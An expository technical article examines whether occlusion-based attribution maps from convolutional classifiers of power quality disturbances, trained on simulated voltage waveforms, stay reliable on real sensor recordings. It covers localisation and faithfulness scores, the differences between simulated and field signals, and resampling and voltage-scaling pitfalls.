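# Do explanations from neural networks trained on synthetic signals hold up on real sensor recordings?

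## What counts as a reliable explanation of a sensor signal

Mains voltage normally follows a sine wave, and a power quality disturbance is a departure from that wave. A common kind is the sag, a short drop to between 10% and 90% of the nominal voltage. Neural networks can sort recorded waveforms by type of disturbance. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) trained two networks to do this using only simulated waveforms, then tested them on two sags that sensors had recorded on the University of Cadiz's power network. Both networks labelled both recordings "sag", with probabilities of 0.996 and 0.954 on the first and 0.996 and 0.638 on the second. For each answer, the researchers also produced a highlight, a strip of colour along the waveform showing which stretches most influenced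 the output. In all four cases, the strongest colour lay on the sag.

An engineer who sees that highlight has to decide how much to trust it. Neither network trained on any field recordings (signals that a sensor measured in normal operation), and a highlight that works well on simulated signals may fail on measured ones.

A synthetic-trained classifier is a network trained only on data from a simulator or a formula. People build them because labelled field recordings are scarce, even where recordings are plentiful. The French transmission operator RTE has published 12,053 disturbance recordings from its 90 kV network without a disturbance class, fault location or onset time. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, wrote a rule-based detector to estimate when the faults among them began, but not when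 they ended. It returned a time for 5,959 recordings. The team checked it by reviewing 300 recordings by hand. The detector had caught 96.6% of the faults in that subset, but about one detection in five was a false alarm or had the wrong onset, and the median timing error was 4.2 milliseconds, a fifth of a cycle.

A simulator removes this problem, because whoever adds a sag to a clean sine wave knows its type and its first and last samples. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that this knowledge also helps with testing explanations, since most other fields lack annotations marking the relevant part of an input.

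The demand for highlights comes from the classifier's users. Machlev, Perl and colleagues write in *Explaining the decisions of power quality disturbance classifiers using latent space features* that power system professionals do not fully trust a network's output when they cannot understand the reasons for it. Classifier outputs increasingly inform decisions on protection and maintenance, where a wrong label is expensive. A highlight gives the engineer something to compare with the physics. For a sag, the highlight should fall where the amplitude drops. If it falls on ordinary cycles, either the network or the highlight is at fault, and telling which takes some care.

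### How occlusion turns a probability into a map

The highlight shows an attribution map, a set of scores for how much each time sample influenced the network's output for one class. Methods such as Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP produce these maps. The Cadiz maps came from occlusion, a simpler method.

Take a recording x and a class c, say "sag". Run the network and note the probability it gives to c. Then overwrite a short window of the signal with a constant, usually zero, run the network again and note the new probability. The relevance of window t is the probability before blanking minus the probability after:

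> R_t = f_c(x) − f_c(x̃_t)

Here f_c is the network's probability for class c, and x̃_t is the signal with window t blanked. Slide the window along and repeat. Neighbouring windows overlap, so most samples lie under several of them, and the score of sample n is the average over all the windows that cover it:

> h[n] = (1 / |T_n|) · Σ R_t, summed over the windows t in T_n

where T_n is the set of windows that cover sample n.

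Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used signals of 640 samples (ten cycles of 64 samples each), with a window of one cycle and a step of 8 samples. That makes 73 window positions, so one map takes 74 runs of the network, including one on the unaltered signal. Suppose the probability of "sag" starts at 0.95, and blanking a cycle inside the sag lowers it to 0.40, while blanking an ordinary cycle lowers it only to 0.93. The two windows then score 0.55 and 0.02, so the map is higher over the sag.

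The averaging limits how sharp a map can be. If a spike one sample wide drives the output, the output drops for every window that covers the spike, so the relevance spreads over nearly a full cycle on either side.

Relevance can also be negative, when blanking a stretch of the signal makes the class more probable. Both 2026 studies take absolute values before scoring a map, so a stretch that counted against "sag" looks the same as one that counted for it.

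Both studies compute their maps with c set to the true class, even for signals that the network misclassified. For those signals, the map shows where some evidence for the true class remains, but it does not explain the network's wrong answer. An engineer with a new recording does not know the true class and will normally use the predicted one.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Localisation is how well the map matches the physical event. Measuring it requires knowing where the event is, but not how the network works.

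Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the network uses, whether or not that makes physical sense. If a network identifies sags from a quirk in the first cycle of every recording, a faithful map marks the first cycle, wherever the sag occurs.

The two come apart in a way that is easiest to see in a grid, with the sag as the example.

| | Map marks the sag | Map marks something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
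| Network uses the sag | Good localisation, faithful | Poor localisation, unfaithful: the method is at fault |
| Network uses something else | Good localisation, unfaithful: a bad network looks sound | Poor localisation, faithful: the network is at fault |

A localisation test can't distinguish between the two cells in either column. The bottom-left cell is the worst case for an engineer, because the picture on the screen is exactly what the physics predicts.

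The remaining meaning is stability across models, which is whether several equally good networks give the same map for the same signal. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi compared three networks with the same architecture and slightly different weights on a signal containing both a sag and flicker, a slow wavering of the amplitude. All three labelled the signal correctly, with comparable accuracy and certainty, but their maps differed on whether the sag, the flicker or both had driven the label.

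Each of those three maps may be faithful to its own network, but their disagreement undermines any general conclusion about the signal. An engineer with only one of the networks would have seen one map and had no hint that the others differed. One check is to train several networks from different random seeds (a deep ensemble) and compare their maps. Even if the maps agree, they may be wrong, because networks trained on data from the same simulator can learn to rely on the same misleading pattern and highlight the same wrong stretch of signal.

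### A map that misses the event may be correct

The bottom-right cell of the grid is easy to forget with synthetic data, because the person who planted the event knows that it determines the label. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that even high accuracy does not guarantee that the network uses the event. In its example, the planted evidence in the images consisted of objects in the centre and objects at the edge. A network trained on these images reached 100% accuracy, but a test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map for this network leaves the centre blank. Scoring that map against all the planted objects would penalise the explanation method for correctly omitting the ones in the centre.

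The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that tells squares from circles perfectly. It might do so using the whole square, its straight sides or just its corners.

Something similar could happen with voltage. Suppose a simulator starts and ends every sag within a single sample. The resulting jumps in the waveform might be enough to identify the class, so a network could learn to rely on them and ignore the lowered cycles in between. It would do very well on simulated test signals. A faithful explanation map would show two bright edges and a dark middle. That map would match the sag poorly, but it would be a useful warning that the network may fail on recordings in which the voltage falls gradually.

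Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, which gave them a ground truth for faithfulness. Their main design counts the pixels of certain colours in an image, so they know exactly which pixels matter. If an attribution method fails on such a network, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because the test covers only images and a few designed networks, which they concede do not fully resemble trained ones.

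Occlusion passed this test only when the blanking value was the true background colour of the images. This matters for voltage signals, where the usual blanking value is zero, which is not neutral. A cycle of zero volts is an interruption, which is itself a disturbance, so blanking an ordinary cycle adds a false event as well as removing information. Blanking a real interruption changes almost nothing, and Chen, Yu and Muttaqi give this as the reason their maps show so little relevance for interruptions.

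Nobody can read the relevant inputs off a trained network's weights, so engineers usually test a map's faithfulness by perturbing the signal in the order the map suggests. The deletion test blanks samples, starting with the most relevant, and tracks how fast the class probability falls. The insertion test starts from a blank signal and restores samples in the same order. Half-blanked signals are unlike anything in the training data, and a network may respond to them unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues built that unpredictability into their hand-made network and used each test to rank attribution methods. The insertion ranking had a rank correlation of 0.02 with the true order, compared with 0.42 when the unpredictability was removed, which is still not high. For deletion, the correlation was 0.47 with the unpredictability and 0.61 without it. The usual tests are therefore unreliable measures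 of faithfulness, the property an engineer most needs to know about.

### Scoring a map against the known event

Localisation is much easier to measure on simulated signals. The generator supplies the clean wave x₀ alongside the disturbed wave x, and the disturbance mask is the set of samples where the two differ by more than a tolerance ε:

> sample n is in the mask if |x[n] − x₀[n]| > ε

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi generate their signals without noise and set ε to zero. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim include noise in their signals, so they apply a small positive tolerance to the disturbance component alone. Field recordings have no x₀, so there is no mask to check the Cadiz maps against. The finding that their relevance lay on the sag is based on looking at the plots.

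Two scores compare a map with the mask. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of total relevance that falls inside the mask:

> RMA = (sum of relevance inside the mask) / (sum of relevance over the whole signal)

Intersection over union (IoU) ignores the amounts and uses only the ranking. If the mask has L samples, take the L samples with the highest scores, count the samples that are in both sets, and divide by the number that are in at least one:

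> IoU = |top L ∩ mask| / |top L ∪ mask|

Take a signal of ten samples with the event on samples 4 to 6, and this map:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the mask | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Relevance | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relevance adds up to 1, and the mask (samples 4 to 6) contains 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 of it, so RMA is 0.8. The three highest scores belong to samples 4, 5 and 3. Two of these are in the mask, and the top three and the mask together cover four samples, so IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. The map is only slightly off, but ranking sample 3 above sample 6 lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5.

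The scores can disagree much more than this. If sample 5 has 0.98 of the relevance and samples 1 and 2 have 0.01 each, RMA rises to 0.98 but IoU drops to 0.2, because two of the top three samples are now outside the mask. If each masked sample instead has 0.12 and the remaining 0.64 is spread evenly over the other seven, the masked samples rank highest and IoU is 1, but RMA is only 0.36.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced RMA in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* because they wanted a score that would not penalise a truthful map. They objected that IoU favours maps covering the whole object, when a network might need only part of it. In the hand-made sag example above, if all the relevance is on the two edges of the sag and the edges are inside the mask, RMA is 1. IoU is calculated from a set number of top-ranked points, so it also includes whichever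 points rank next after the edges.

They also stated that every localisation score relies on the assumption that the output depends on the object and not on its surroundings. This assumption often fails for photographs, and they cite classifiers that report a herd of sheep in a picture of a green hillside with no sheep. Their own images place coloured shapes on a uniform plane, so the background carries no information. Voltage signals fall between these two cases, because a sag is a drop relative to the normal cycles around it, and a network may well use those cycles for comparison. Some relevance outside the mask could therefore be legitimate, and neither score allows for that.

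### What a map scores by chance

An uninformative map scores above zero on both RMA and IoU. Let L be the number of samples in the mask and p the fraction of all samples that this represents. A flat map puts a fraction p of its relevance inside the mask, so its RMA is p. A random ranking places about pL of its top L samples in the mask. The union of those top L samples and the mask then has about 2L − pL samples, so the IoU is roughly p/(2 − p).

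| Fraction of the signal in the mask | RMA of a flat map | IoU of a random map, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 639 samples of 640 | 0.9984 | 0.9969 |

The ten-sample example has p = 0.3, so its RMA of 0.8 and IoU of 0.5 are both well above chance. (With so few samples the approximation runs a little low: the exact average IoU of a random ranking there is 0.20. That is also what the map with 0.98 of its relevance on one sample scored.)

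The last row of the table is there because of flicker, which changes the amplitude throughout the recording, so practically every sample is in the mask. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi report an RMA of 0.9984 and an IoU of 0.9969 for flicker, but these equal the chance values to four decimal places, so a map of noise would have scored the same.

Chen, Yu, Li and Lim acknowledge the problem. In their benchmark, eight of the 15 disturbance types reach an IoU of about 0.997 under almost every method. All eight are flicker, harmonics (distortion at multiples of the mains frequency) or mixtures that include one of the two. They therefore report separate averages for the other seven types. For a single network with occlusion, the average IoU is 0.65 over all 15 types and 0.26 over the seven, and the average RMA drops from 0.61 to 0.17. If the same eight types are left out of the per-class results that Chen,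 Yu and Muttaqi give for their single network, its average IoU drops from 0.72 to 0.40 and its average RMA from 0.67 to 0.30.

Even for one type of event, the score is specific to the network and set-up. Both studies apply occlusion to simulated sags with a window of about one cycle, but the single-network IoU for sags is 0.67 for a larger network on noise-free signals and 0.29 for a lightweight network on noisy signals. An RMA also needs caution, because its meaning depends on how much of each recording the event fills. The larger network's RMA of 0.58 on sags would be a strong result if the sags filled a tenth of each recording, but barely better than a flat map if they filled half.

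## How simulated signals differ from field recordings

A simulator can supply a disturbance mask because it builds each signal from known parts. A classifier trained on synthetic signals can learn only from those parts, but field recordings also contain parts that the simulator doesn't include.

### Making a sag from a formula

The simulator starts with a pure sine wave:

> x₀(t) = A · sin(ωt + φ)

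Here A is the peak amplitude, ω is 2π times the mains frequency, and φ is the phase, the point in the cycle at which the recording starts. To make a sag, the simulator scales the wave down for a while. Abdullah, Usman and colleagues (2026), in *Design of a Multi-Complex Disturbance Generator Using Virtual Instrumentation*, give the usual formula, which amounts to this:

> x(t) = [1 − α · (u(t − t₁) − u(t − t₂))] · x₀(t)

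The sag has depth α, starts at t₁ and ends at t₂. The step function u is 0 when its argument is negative and 1 otherwise, so the factor in square brackets is 1 − α during the sag and 1 before and after it. With α = 0.4, t₁ = 60 ms and t₂ = 120 ms, a 50 Hz wave runs at 60% of its normal amplitude for three cycles. The depth ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the sag can last from one cycle to one cycle less than the whole recording.

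Other events need only small changes. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives a swell, and a depth above 0.9 gives an interruption. For flicker, the simulator varies the amplitude by 5% to 10%, 8 to 25 times a second. For harmonics, it adds waves at three, five and seven times the mains frequency, each with 5% to 15% of the main amplitude. If the user wants noise, the simulator adds a small random number to every sample.

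Both 2026 studies use signals that last ten cycles at 50 Hz and are sampled 3,200 times a second, giving 640 samples each. The signals fall into 16 classes, made up of an undisturbed wave and 15 disturbance types, of which nine are single events and six are mixtures, such as a sag with harmonics. Each study uses 12,960 waveforms for training and 1,440 for validation.

However, the signals came from different generators. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used an open-source program that Machlev and others published in 2021, with the noise switched off. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim followed the synthetic set-up of XPQRS, the Expert Power Quality Recognition System, which Khan, Aziz and Usman published in 2023. They report additive noise in their records but not its level, so a reader can't tell whether their network trained on cleaner or noisier signals than a real sensor produces.

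The name XPQRS does not always refer to the same benchmark. Abdullah and colleagues, whose team includes the three XPQRS authors, ran the system on signals sampled 5,000 times a second. Their 15 classes include the undisturbed wave. They also include sags and swells combined with oscillatory transients (short bursts of ringing), which the 2026 studies leave out.

### What a field recording adds

The single networks in the two studies labelled about 98% of simulated test signals correctly. The test signals came from the same generator as the training signals, and such a test can miss errors that would appear on data from another source. Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, trained classifiers on seven sets of sensor data, including vibration, pressure and sound. When they split each set at random into training and test data, every type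 of model was highly accurate. When they held out a whole group, such as one machine or one motor load, accuracy fell significantly. All of their data were real, so a change of machine or working conditions was enough to lower accuracy, even without a switch from simulated to real signals.

The network's design affects how a change in the signal might move an attribution map. Both 2026 studies use convolutional networks, in which small filters slide along the signal and respond to short patterns. Based on the published layer sizes, a filter in the last convolutional layer covers 17 samples (about a quarter of a cycle) in the larger network and 11 samples (about a sixth) in the lightweight one. Each network then keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs in the recording.

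If a filter responds more strongly to a burst of sensor noise in an ordinary cycle than to the sag, the burst replaces the sag in that filter's output. Other filters may still respond to the sag and preserve the label. But blanking the noisy cycle changes the probability, so the explanation assigns relevance to that cycle.

Engineers measure noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a lower number means more noise. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi added noise to their test signals without retraining the network. In half of the tests, they also added background harmonics at five times the mains frequency (5% of the main amplitude) and seven times (3%).

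| Signal-to-noise ratio | Typical noise, as a share of a sine wave's peak | Accuracy | Accuracy with background harmonics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 0% | 98.3% | not reported |
| 30 dB | 2.2% | 50.3% | 46.0% |
| 20 dB | 7.1% | 30.0% | 27.9% |
| 10 dB | 22% | 12.4% | 12.8% |

Noise of about 2% of the peak voltage, which is hard to see on a plot, halved the accuracy. Real power grids may have less noise than this. Abdullah and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of real disturbance waveforms at about 45 dB, which corresponds to noise of about 0.4% of the peak, less than a fifth of the amplitude in the mildest test. The results show that a neural network trained on clean signals is sensitive to noise, but they do not show how accurate it would be under typical field noise.

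Background harmonics distort every cycle in the same way. When occlusion blanks one cycle, the other nine still have the same distortion, so each filter's strongest response may hardly change. Occlusion would then assign the harmonics very little relevance even if they strongly affected the output.

**Amplitude errors.** A network trained on waves with a peak of exactly 1 learns to treat that amplitude as normal. If the sensor's scale is 7% too low, every ordinary cycle looks like a very shallow sag. The network may still correctly label a recording that contains a real sag, but the explanation can assign some of the relevance to the cycles around it. A constant offset makes the peaks larger on one side of zero and smaller on the other.

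**Drifting frequency.** At 47 Hz, 640 samples hold 9.4 cycles instead of ten, and one cycle takes up 68 samples instead of 64. A 64-sample occlusion window no longer removes a whole cycle, so the map can rise and fall with the position of the window. The wave also crosses zero 6% less steeply, as it would if its amplitude were 6% lower. A filter that covers a fraction of a cycle could easily respond to both changes in the same way.

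In the formula, the sag reaches its full depth instantly. The resulting voltage jump is α · A · |sin(ωt₁ + φ)|, so a sag of depth 0.4 that begins at the wave's peak causes a jump of 0.4A, while one that begins at a zero crossing causes none. If a simulator always uses the same starting phase and places sags at similar times, it will produce a narrow range of jumps, which a network may learn to depend on.

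Field recordings are less likely than simulated signals to contain sudden jumps in voltage. Some voltages fall gradually, and even when the fall is sudden, the sensor and filters remove high frequencies and spread the change over several samples. A network that relied on sharp edges might still recognise the sag from its lowered cycles, but the relevance would then move from the edges of the sag to its middle.

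Simulated and recorded events also differ in length. Todeschini, Kheta and Giannetti (2022) collected recordings from monitors in Britain, Singapore and South Africa for *An image-based deep transfer learning approach to classify power quality disturbances*. Disturbances in these recordings typically lasted three to five cycles, whereas the formula allows one to nine cycles in a ten-cycle recording. This difference directly affects the localisation scores because a map's chance score depends on the length of the event.

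Disturbances can overlap in field recordings. One of the two Cadiz sags in Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's study also has commutation notches, brief dips that power electronics cause when they switch current from one path to another. The benchmark has separate classes for notches and sags but none for both together. Both networks classified the recording as a sag, and the notches received far less relevance than the sag. In another recording, notches might count as evidence against "sag", and the researchers' use of absolute values would hide this.

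**Class frequencies.** Abdullah and colleagues generated 500 signals of each class, so 14 out of 15 signals contained a disturbance. Most of a recording from a real network is ordinary voltage. In *Ensemble learning for event detection and disturbance classification in power quality data*, Shiroya, Dey and Rana (2026) labelled a year of one-minute measurements from an English solar farm and trained four types of model on them. When the classes were left at their natural frequencies, the best F1 score (a combined measure of missed events and false alarms, averaged over the classes) was 0.46. Adding artificial examples of the rare classes to the training data raised it to 0.67.

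How rare an event is affects which maps an engineer sees, though not the map for any one recording. Suppose one window in 1,000 contains a sag, and a network detects 98% of sags but also labels 2% of ordinary windows "sag". In 100,000 windows, it detects 98 of the 100 sags and raises 1,998 false alarms, so about 95% of the "sag" maps are for false alarms.

### When the same waveform gets a different label

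Differences in noise, scale and frequency change the inputs but not their correct labels. For example, a sag with added noise should still be labeled a sag. In other cases, the same waveform has a different correct label because the people who label field recordings use different definitions from those used in the simulator. The first kind of shift changes p(x), the distribution of signals, and the second changes p(y|x), the probability of each label given the signal.

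The undisturbed class, for example, is a pure sine wave in the simulator, apart from any added noise. Todeschini and colleagues call a waveform normal if it complies with power quality standards, which tolerate some distortion. According to Abdullah and colleagues, one widely used standard permits 5% voltage distortion on distribution networks. An engineer can therefore consider a slightly distorted wave normal even though the simulator's undisturbed class contains nothing like it.

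The harmonics test has the same problem. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi treated their added harmonics as background, so a sag with harmonics was still labelled "sag". But the larger of the two harmonics, at 5%, falls within the range that Abdullah and colleagues use to generate the harmonics class. A network that output "sag with harmonics" would have described the waveform fairly well but been marked wrong. Some of the extra two to four percentage points lost at 30 and 20 dB may come from such mismatches.

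Changing the label also changes the ground truth for the explanation. The disturbance mask covers the sag if the label is "sag", but nearly the whole recording if the label is "sag with harmonics". A map that marks everything as relevant would score poorly with the first label and almost perfectly with the second. Filtering and rescaling can't fix this, so the engineer has to write down what each label means and apply those definitions to both the simulated and the field signals.

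### Measuring the gap before trusting a map

An engineer can check how far the recordings are from the training signals without labelling the disturbances by type. It is best to compare ordinary cycles from both sources first, because otherwise any difference may only be due to one set containing more disturbances.

An amplitude histogram shows how often the voltage takes each value. For a pure sine wave, it has two tall peaks at the extremes, because the voltage changes slowly there. A scale error changes the distance between the peaks, an offset shifts both in the same direction, and noise blurs them. The histogram doesn't preserve the order of the samples, so it contains little information about the shape of event edges.

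A spectrum shows how much of the signal lies at each frequency. Ten cycles of 50 Hz mains last 0.2 seconds, so the spectrum of a ten-cycle window has one point every 5 Hz. A clean 50 Hz wave appears at a single point, while a 49.8 Hz wave falls between points and spreads across several of them. Harmonics appear at multiples of the mains frequency, noise raises the level between them, and a sensor with limited bandwidth weakens the high frequencies. Comparing the average spectrum of the simulated signals with that of the field recordings, along with the spread around each average, will reveal most of the differences that affect whole recordings.

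To find differences that these plots miss, the engineer can train a small classifier to tell synthetic signals from field recordings. The engineer should test it on recordings it wasn't trained on, ideally from a different site, because windows from one recording share the same background. The usual metric is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen field window gets a higher "field" score than a randomly chosen synthetic one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier can't separate the two kinds of signal, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. If the AUROC is high, an occlusion map of the classifier can help locate the difference.

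Chen, Yu and Muttaqi cut the Cadiz recordings into 104 windows, without selecting them by hand, and compared these with 150 simulated signals. They used the disturbance network's own uncertainty, rather than a new classifier, to separate the two groups, and the AUROC was 0.61. The spread of the network's explanations separated them better, at 0.73. For simulated signals at 47 and 52 Hz, the uncertainty scored 0.73 and 0.80, so the network reacted more to a wrong frequency than to real data.

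The score of 0.61 is weak evidence that the gap is small, because a network can assign high confidence to signals quite unlike its training data. The sample is also small. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.69, and the true uncertainty is larger because up to four windows came from the same recording.

If a classifier built to tell simulated signals from field recordings has an AUROC of 0.5, it found no difference in these recordings, but a larger classifier might, and the sample may not include rare types of events. The test also covers only the inputs, so the labels could still have different meanings in the two sets. A high AUROC doesn't prove that the difference is harmful, because the disturbance network may ignore it.

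### Accuracy on real disturbances

The direct test is to train a classifier on synthetic signals, run it on labelled field recordings and count the errors. Little evidence of this kind has been published.

| Study | Simulated test signals | Real or hardware-generated signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, Yu and Muttaqi | 98.2% | Two sags, both correct with each of two networks |
| Chen, Yu, Li and Lim | 97.7% for one network, 98.1% for five combined | Two sags, both correct |
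| Abdullah and colleagues, testing XPQRS | 96.5% | 92.55%, after training on the same kind of hardware-generated signals |

The six correct answers in the first two rows come from at most four recordings, all from the Cadiz network. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim chose windows with clear sags by hand, and for one window the ensemble also gave some probability to an oscillatory transient. A classifier with only 22% accuracy on such sags would still get two out of two right about one time in 20. Neither study reports accuracy on field data for the other 13 single and mixed disturbances, or even for swells.

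The 92.55% in the last row is weak evidence of how well a classifier trained on synthetic signals works on field recordings. Abdullah and colleagues sent formula-based waveforms through a signal-generating card, recorded the output voltage, and trained and tested XPQRS on different parts of that collection. The signals were physical voltages, but the events came from formulas and the classifier had already trained on the card's output. XPQRS also differs from a neural network because it calculates a few features from the signal instead of learning them.

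Older work has the same gap. Todeschini and colleagues describe a method for wind turbine generators that its developers trained on synthetic data and tested on two sets of real signals. The developers reported up to 100% accuracy on the synthetic data but gave no accuracy figure for the real signals.

About 140 independent recordings would be enough for a useful test, since they would estimate an accuracy near 90% to within five percentage points. Todeschini and colleagues obtained 154 test recordings in three months from a free online map of power quality monitors, which supplies waveforms with event labels. They tested a network trained on real data, but the same source could be used to test one trained on synthetic signals. Such a test would cover only normal voltage, sags, swells and interruptions, and because the monitors record three phases, the tester would have to find the phase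 on which each event occurred.

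## Preparing field recordings: resampling, normalisation and choice of cycles

A field recording rarely has the same sampling rate, voltage scale and length as the synthetic signals used to train the classifier, so an engineer has to convert it before running the network. The attribution map then describes the converted signal. If the conversion has hidden a voltage sag or created a false one, the map can correctly show what the network relied on and still mislead the engineer about the grid.

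Chen, Yu, Li and Lim describe how they converted the University of Cadiz recordings:

1. Apply a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies.
2. Resample from 20,000 to 3,200 samples a second.
3. Divide the voltage by 300 V, so that it roughly matches the simulated waves, which have a peak near 1.
4. Cut the result into windows of 640 samples, or ten cycles at 50 Hz.
5. Pick out by hand the windows with clear sags, and run the network on them without further training.

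Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used the same recordings and a similar processing chain. They write that they normalised the signals but do not give the divisor, so the two studies may have fed their networks different amplitudes.

Accounts of the raw data also differ. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim describe five years of continuous measurements. *Real-life Power Quality Sags*, by Florencias-Oliveros, Espinosa-Gavira and colleagues, who published the data, describes separate sags from a five-year period, each shorter than three seconds. In *Analysis of public datasets of power quality distortions*, Dominguez-Gimeno, Igual and Medrano (2020) report 27 recordings from 2011 and 2012, each 50 or 100 cycles long. At those lengths, the recordings total less than a minute of voltage, far too little to show how often a network raises false alarms in normal operation.

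### Resampling

Resampling from 20,000 to 3,200 samples a second multiplies the rate by 4/25, so ten cycles go from 4,000 samples to 640. In principle, the software inserts three zeros after every sample, which raises the rate to 80,000, then applies a low-pass filter and keeps every 25th sample. The polyphase method that Chen, Yu, Li and Lim used gives the same output but skips the arithmetic for samples it would discard.

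A signal with 3,200 samples a second can only represent frequencies below 1,600 Hz, half the sampling rate. Unless a filter removes them first, higher frequencies reappear as lower ones, an error called aliasing. Ringing at 2,950 Hz, for example, would show up at 3,200 − 2,950 = 250 Hz, which is five times the mains frequency. The network might then output "harmonics", and a faithful map would mark the distortion, so the label and the map would match even though the grid never had that harmonic.

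The filter prevents this by removing everything above 1,600 Hz, including real events. A spike that fills one sample of the raw recording lasts 50 microseconds. An ideal 1,600 Hz filter reduces it to 16% of its height and spreads it over about two of the new, longer samples. If the later steps then leave it lost in noise, no explanation method can recover it. Dominguez-Gimeno and colleagues judged the sampling rates of the public datasets, which start at 7,700 Hz, suitable for almost all types of disturbance. The networks in both 2026 studies work at less than half that rate. An engineer who needs explanations of fast transients has to keep a higher rate and train on signals simulated at that rate.

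The simulator makes the mismatch worse if it calculates its signals directly at 3,200 samples a second. A simulated spike can then be one sample wide and keep its full height, which rarely happens in a filtered field recording. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim describe the filter only as a step for the field recordings. A simple remedy is to generate the training signals at 20,000 samples a second and pass them through the same filter and resampler. The engineer should then recalculate the disturbance masks, because the filter spreads each event slightly beyond its original samples.

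Filters can also shift an event in time. A common type with 101 symmetrical coefficients delays the signal by 50 samples, or 2.5 milliseconds at the raw rate. After resampling, the delay is eight samples, so a map drawn over the raw recording would start eight samples late. Chen, Yu, Li and Lim avoided the delay with a zero-phase filter, which uses samples from both before and after each point. But this lets a sudden voltage drop affect the waveform slightly before the drop begins, so a little relevance just ahead of a sharp edge may come from the filter.

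The sampling rate also has to suit the grid frequency. At 3,200 samples a second, one cycle takes 64 samples on a 50 Hz grid but 53.3 on a 60 Hz grid. On the 60 Hz grid, a 640-sample window therefore holds 12 cycles instead of 10, and a 64-sample occlusion window blanks 1.2 cycles instead of one. Resampling the 60 Hz recordings to 3,840 samples a second restores 64 samples per cycle.

This fix works well for harmonics and notches, which keep their place in the cycle. It is less suitable for ringing, whose frequency doesn't depend on the mains. When the network treats 3,840 samples per second as 3,200, ringing at 500 Hz looks like ringing at 417 Hz. This shift may matter, depending on the range of frequencies in the training data.

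### Scaling the voltage

Engineers usually state mains voltage as an RMS (root mean square) value, which for a sine wave is the peak divided by √2. The Cadiz dataset's description gives no supply voltage, so the best available evidence comes from later measurements by the same research group. In *Statistical Dataset and Data Acquisition System for Monitoring the Voltage and Frequency*, Fernández-Morales, González-de la Rosa and colleagues (2022) measured RMS voltages between about 222 and 232 V at a wall socket in a university building, where the nominal value was 230 V.

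If the sags came from a 230 V supply, dividing by 300 V gives ordinary cycles that are too tall:

> peak = 230 V × √2 ≈ 325 V
>
> peak after scaling = 325 / 300 ≈ 1.08

A sag to 85% of nominal voltage then has a scaled peak of 0.85 × 1.08 ≈ 0.92, which is above the 0.9 limit, so it no longer counts as a sag. The same happens to every sag that leaves between 83% and 90% of the nominal voltage.

The error has the opposite effect on swells. A swell usually starts at 110% of nominal, but dividing by 300 V gives an ordinary supply a scaled peak of 1.1 at only 233 V RMS. The highest voltages in the wall-socket measurements come within about 1 V of that.

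These calculations don't prove that the network mislabels such signals, because it may compare the sag with the cycles around it. In tests by Chen, Yu, Li and Lim on simulated signals, scale errors of 5% disturbed the maps less than noise did, but the error here would be 8%. 300 V may also have been the right divisor, but only if the supply was 212 V or a probe setting lowered the recorded values. Anyone with the data can check by plotting the ordinary cycles after division to see whether they peak near 1.

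A more common mistake is to divide by the nominal RMS value of 230 V, which gives every ordinary cycle a peak of 1.41 and makes it look like a large swell throughout.

Some software scales each window separately instead of using a chosen divisor. It may divide the window by its largest absolute value, or calculate z-scores by subtracting the window's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The table shows what each method does to a clean wave with a true peak of 1.

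| Ten-cycle window | Correct fixed divisor | Divide by the window's maximum | Z-scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Three cycles sag to 0.6 | ordinary 1, sag 0.6 | ordinary 1, sag 0.6 | ordinary 1.57, sag 0.94 |
| All ten cycles sag to 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Three cycles swell to 1.4 | ordinary 1, swell 1.4 | ordinary 0.71, swell 1 | ordinary 1.25, swell 1.74 |

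In the third row, both forms of per-window scaling erase the sag. The network receives the same numbers as for an ordinary window, so no map can mark the sag. In the last row, dividing by the maximum makes a three-cycle swell look like a seven-cycle sag. The output "sag" is then reasonable for the scaled input, and a faithful map might highlight the seven normal cycles.

Z-scores keep the ratio between the sag and the ordinary cycles, but they make the height of an ordinary cycle depend on the sag's length and depth. Training the network on z-scores helps it handle this variation but doesn't recover a sag that fills the window.

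Per-window scaling can also interfere with occlusion. Suppose one of ten cycles swells to 1.4 times the normal amplitude. Scaling the window to a peak of 1 reduces the other nine cycles to 0.71. If the software recalculates the scale each time it blanks part of the signal, blanking the swell raises those nine cycles to 1. The change in probability then reflects both the missing cycle and the larger amplitude of the other nine. The engineer should calculate the scale only once, before blanking.

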